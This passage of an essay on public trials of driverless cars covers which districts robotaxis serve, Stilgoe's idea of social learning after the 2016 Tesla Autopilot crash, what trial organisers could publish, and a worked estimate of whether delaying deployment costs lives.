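A driverless taxi company can leave a whole district off its map, or drive through it constantly and seldom stop, even though its cars have no driver to refuse passengers out of prejudice. Suppose a fleet drives 100,000 miles a month in each of two districts, and 10,000 rides start or end in the first but 2,000 in the second. Residents put up with 10 miles of driving per ride in the first district and 50 in the second. A company could publish that comparison from data it already holds without identifying any passenger.

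The California commission's goals for its programme include better transport for low-income and disadvantaged communities, and it said it would collect data on progress. But when it approved the San Francisco services, it did not require the companies to serve particular districts or provide wheelchair-accessible cars, so people in wheelchairs could encounter the cars at crossings but be unable to ride in them.

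### Who learns from the experiment?

A trial is easier to justify if the people exposed to it, and not only the company, learn something from it. Stilgoe asks in *Machine learning, social learning and the governance of self-driving cars*, "Who is learning, what are they learning and how are they learning?" A trial can greatly improve the company's software through machine learning while producing hardly any social learning, the process by which citizens, regulators and other companies come to understand the technology and decide what to do about it.

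Stilgoe's main example is a crash in Florida in May 2016. Joshua Brown died when his Tesla, running on its Autopilot driver-assistance system, hit a white lorry crossing his path. The public heard about it in late June. Tesla changed the software to rely more on radar and made drivers touch the wheel more often. NHTSA advised drivers to read their manuals. Crash investigators could reconstruct the last minutes from data Tesla volunteered, but they could not see how Autopilot had made its decisions. Stilgoe calls this a "privatization of learning". Autopilot was not an autonomous vehicle, but companies that develop autonomous vehicles also keep much of what they learn to themselves.

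Official reports can leave out most of the experiment. According to Stilgoe, Tesla said its customers had driven more than a billion miles on Autopilot by the end of 2016, but its report to the California DMV for that year covered 550 miles by four test cars.

San Francisco's officials faced the same difficulty. Cruise and Waymo first told them how many cars they had on the road at a meeting on 7 August 2023, three days before the vote. Waymo also reported that staff had gone out to retrieve a car 58 times, with an average delay of ten minutes. SFMTA pointed out that the companies had defined this measure themselves. It left out cars that staff moved remotely, and Waymo had not explained when it began timing each delay. The city's own log held almost 600 incidents from the year to June 2023, but it included only those that someone happened to report. Neither figure shows how often the cars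 blocked a street.

#### What a trial should publish

For the public to learn as much as it reasonably can, an organiser would have to publish:

- the questions the trial is meant to answer, and the results that would end it
- a readable safety case before the first car arrives, as TRL did for FiveAI's London trials in the free TRL's *StreetWise Abridged Safety Case for public road trials of Automated Vehicles*
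- the miles driven on each street, by time of day and software version
- every stop that blocked traffic, with its length, and every near miss and takeover, with its cause
- complaints, and what the organiser did about them
- where riders came from, and who could not use the service
- the findings, including the unflattering ones

None of this requires a company to release its software. Mileage figures for individual streets could reveal something about its commercial plans, so delaying their publication by a few months would be reasonable. Reports of blocked roads and near misses should come out much sooner, while residents can still act on them.

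GATEway was more open than most trials. It published its full findings and offered its datasets to other researchers, according to Ames (2018), in *'GATEway was just the beginning'*. TRL's two accounts of the same pods show why full publication matters. In the closing summary, 92% of riders felt quite or very safe, and the negative comments were mostly about slowness or doubts over complicated roads. In the detailed report, 86% felt safe, and riders also described pods that lurched, scraped street furniture, or met head-on with neither giving way. The two percentages may come from different sets of answers, but a resident who read only the summary would not have learned about the scrapes.

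Many people see aviation as the model. *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars*, in Issues in Science and Technology, attributes part of the improvement in air safety to American crash investigators publishing what they learn from each accident. In 2017, for the first time in the jet age, nobody died in a commercial passenger jet crash.

Publishing more will not help much if organisers have already decided what people should conclude. *Rejecting acceptance* criticises public engagement that expects awareness to lead to acceptance and then to adoption, because this approach treats people as future users rather than citizens. People who learn from a trial may decide they don't want the service, and organisers should count that as a finding.

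### Do strict conditions cost lives?

The strongest objection to these conditions is that meeting them takes time, and people die on the roads in the meantime. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, made this argument after the Florida crash, saying that if Autopilot had been universally available, it would have saved about half a million of the more than one million people who die on the world's roads each year. He later told journalists that if a negative article put people off autonomous vehicles, "you're killing people".

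A delay in deploying autonomous vehicles causes roughly *D* × *s* × *r* × *t* deaths, where *D* is the number of road deaths a year, *s* the share of driving the vehicles would take over, *r* the proportion of deaths they would prevent on those miles, and *t* the delay in years. For *D*, the table uses the 40,901 road deaths in the United States in 2023.

| Assumption | Delay | Effect of the delay |
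|---|---|---|
| Vehicles take over all driving and halve deaths | 1 year | About 20,450 more deaths |
| Vehicles take over 1% of driving and prevent 80% of deaths | 1 year | About 330 more deaths |
| Vehicles take over 1% of driving and prevent 80% of deaths | 30 days | About 27 more deaths |
| Vehicles take over 1% of driving and are twice as deadly as human drivers | 1 year | About 410 fewer deaths |

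The first assumption is about safety. Musk assumed that Autopilot would halve deaths, although nobody had the evidence to show that in 2016. For a prototype, even the sign of *r* is unknown, and in the last row of the table delay saves lives. Waymo's record makes the objection much stronger today than it was in 2016. Its cars had about 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers would have had. If a Waymo fleet replaced 10 million miles of human driving a year in a new city, each month's delay would mean two or three more injury crashes. A council that delays such a fleet should be able to say what it gains by doing so.

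Stilgoe replies to Musk that people reasonably care about more than the total number of deaths, including who controls a risk, whether it is fair, and whether it could cause new kinds of disaster, such as a software fault in every car at once. These concerns are a good reason to regulate autonomous vehicles differently from human drivers, but a weaker reason to accept many more deaths. Anyone who uses them to justify more deaths should say how many they would accept.

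The objection also assumes that each month that conditions add to a trial delays the benefits by a month. In 2023 San Francisco asked for 30 days of public review of each company's performance data before any expansion. Cruise avoided that delay, but its driverless operations ended within weeks of the October crash, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024. Public review might not have prevented the crash, but Cruise lost far more time to the crash and its aftermath than the city had asked for.

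The third assumption is that nothing else would save those lives in the meantime. Stilgoe mentions Vision Zero, a strategy that began in Sweden and spreads responsibility for safety across vehicles, road design, law and social norms. Governments can lower speed limits, build protected crossings and require automatic emergency braking while trials continue. These measures also protect people from the human drivers who will share the road with autonomous vehicles for many years. They do not make autonomous vehicles unnecessary, but they reduce the number of deaths a delay can cause.

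The conditions also differ in how much time they take. A company that has written a safety case can publish a short version almost at once, and it can report near misses while the cars are running. Laying a fire hose across a test track takes a day. A company can consult residents about routes while it is still testing on the track. Democratic approval is slower and may take months, and no organiser can fully provide the freedom to withdraw on a public street.

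The case for waiting is strong when a prototype has no safety record, because the trial may kill people and the lives it might save are years away. A long wait for approval on safety grounds is hard to defend when a system has a good record over hundreds of millions of miles. The organiser should still have to keep its cars out of the way of fire crews and publish what happens on each street and who gets to ride, but it can meet these conditions without keeping cars off the road.
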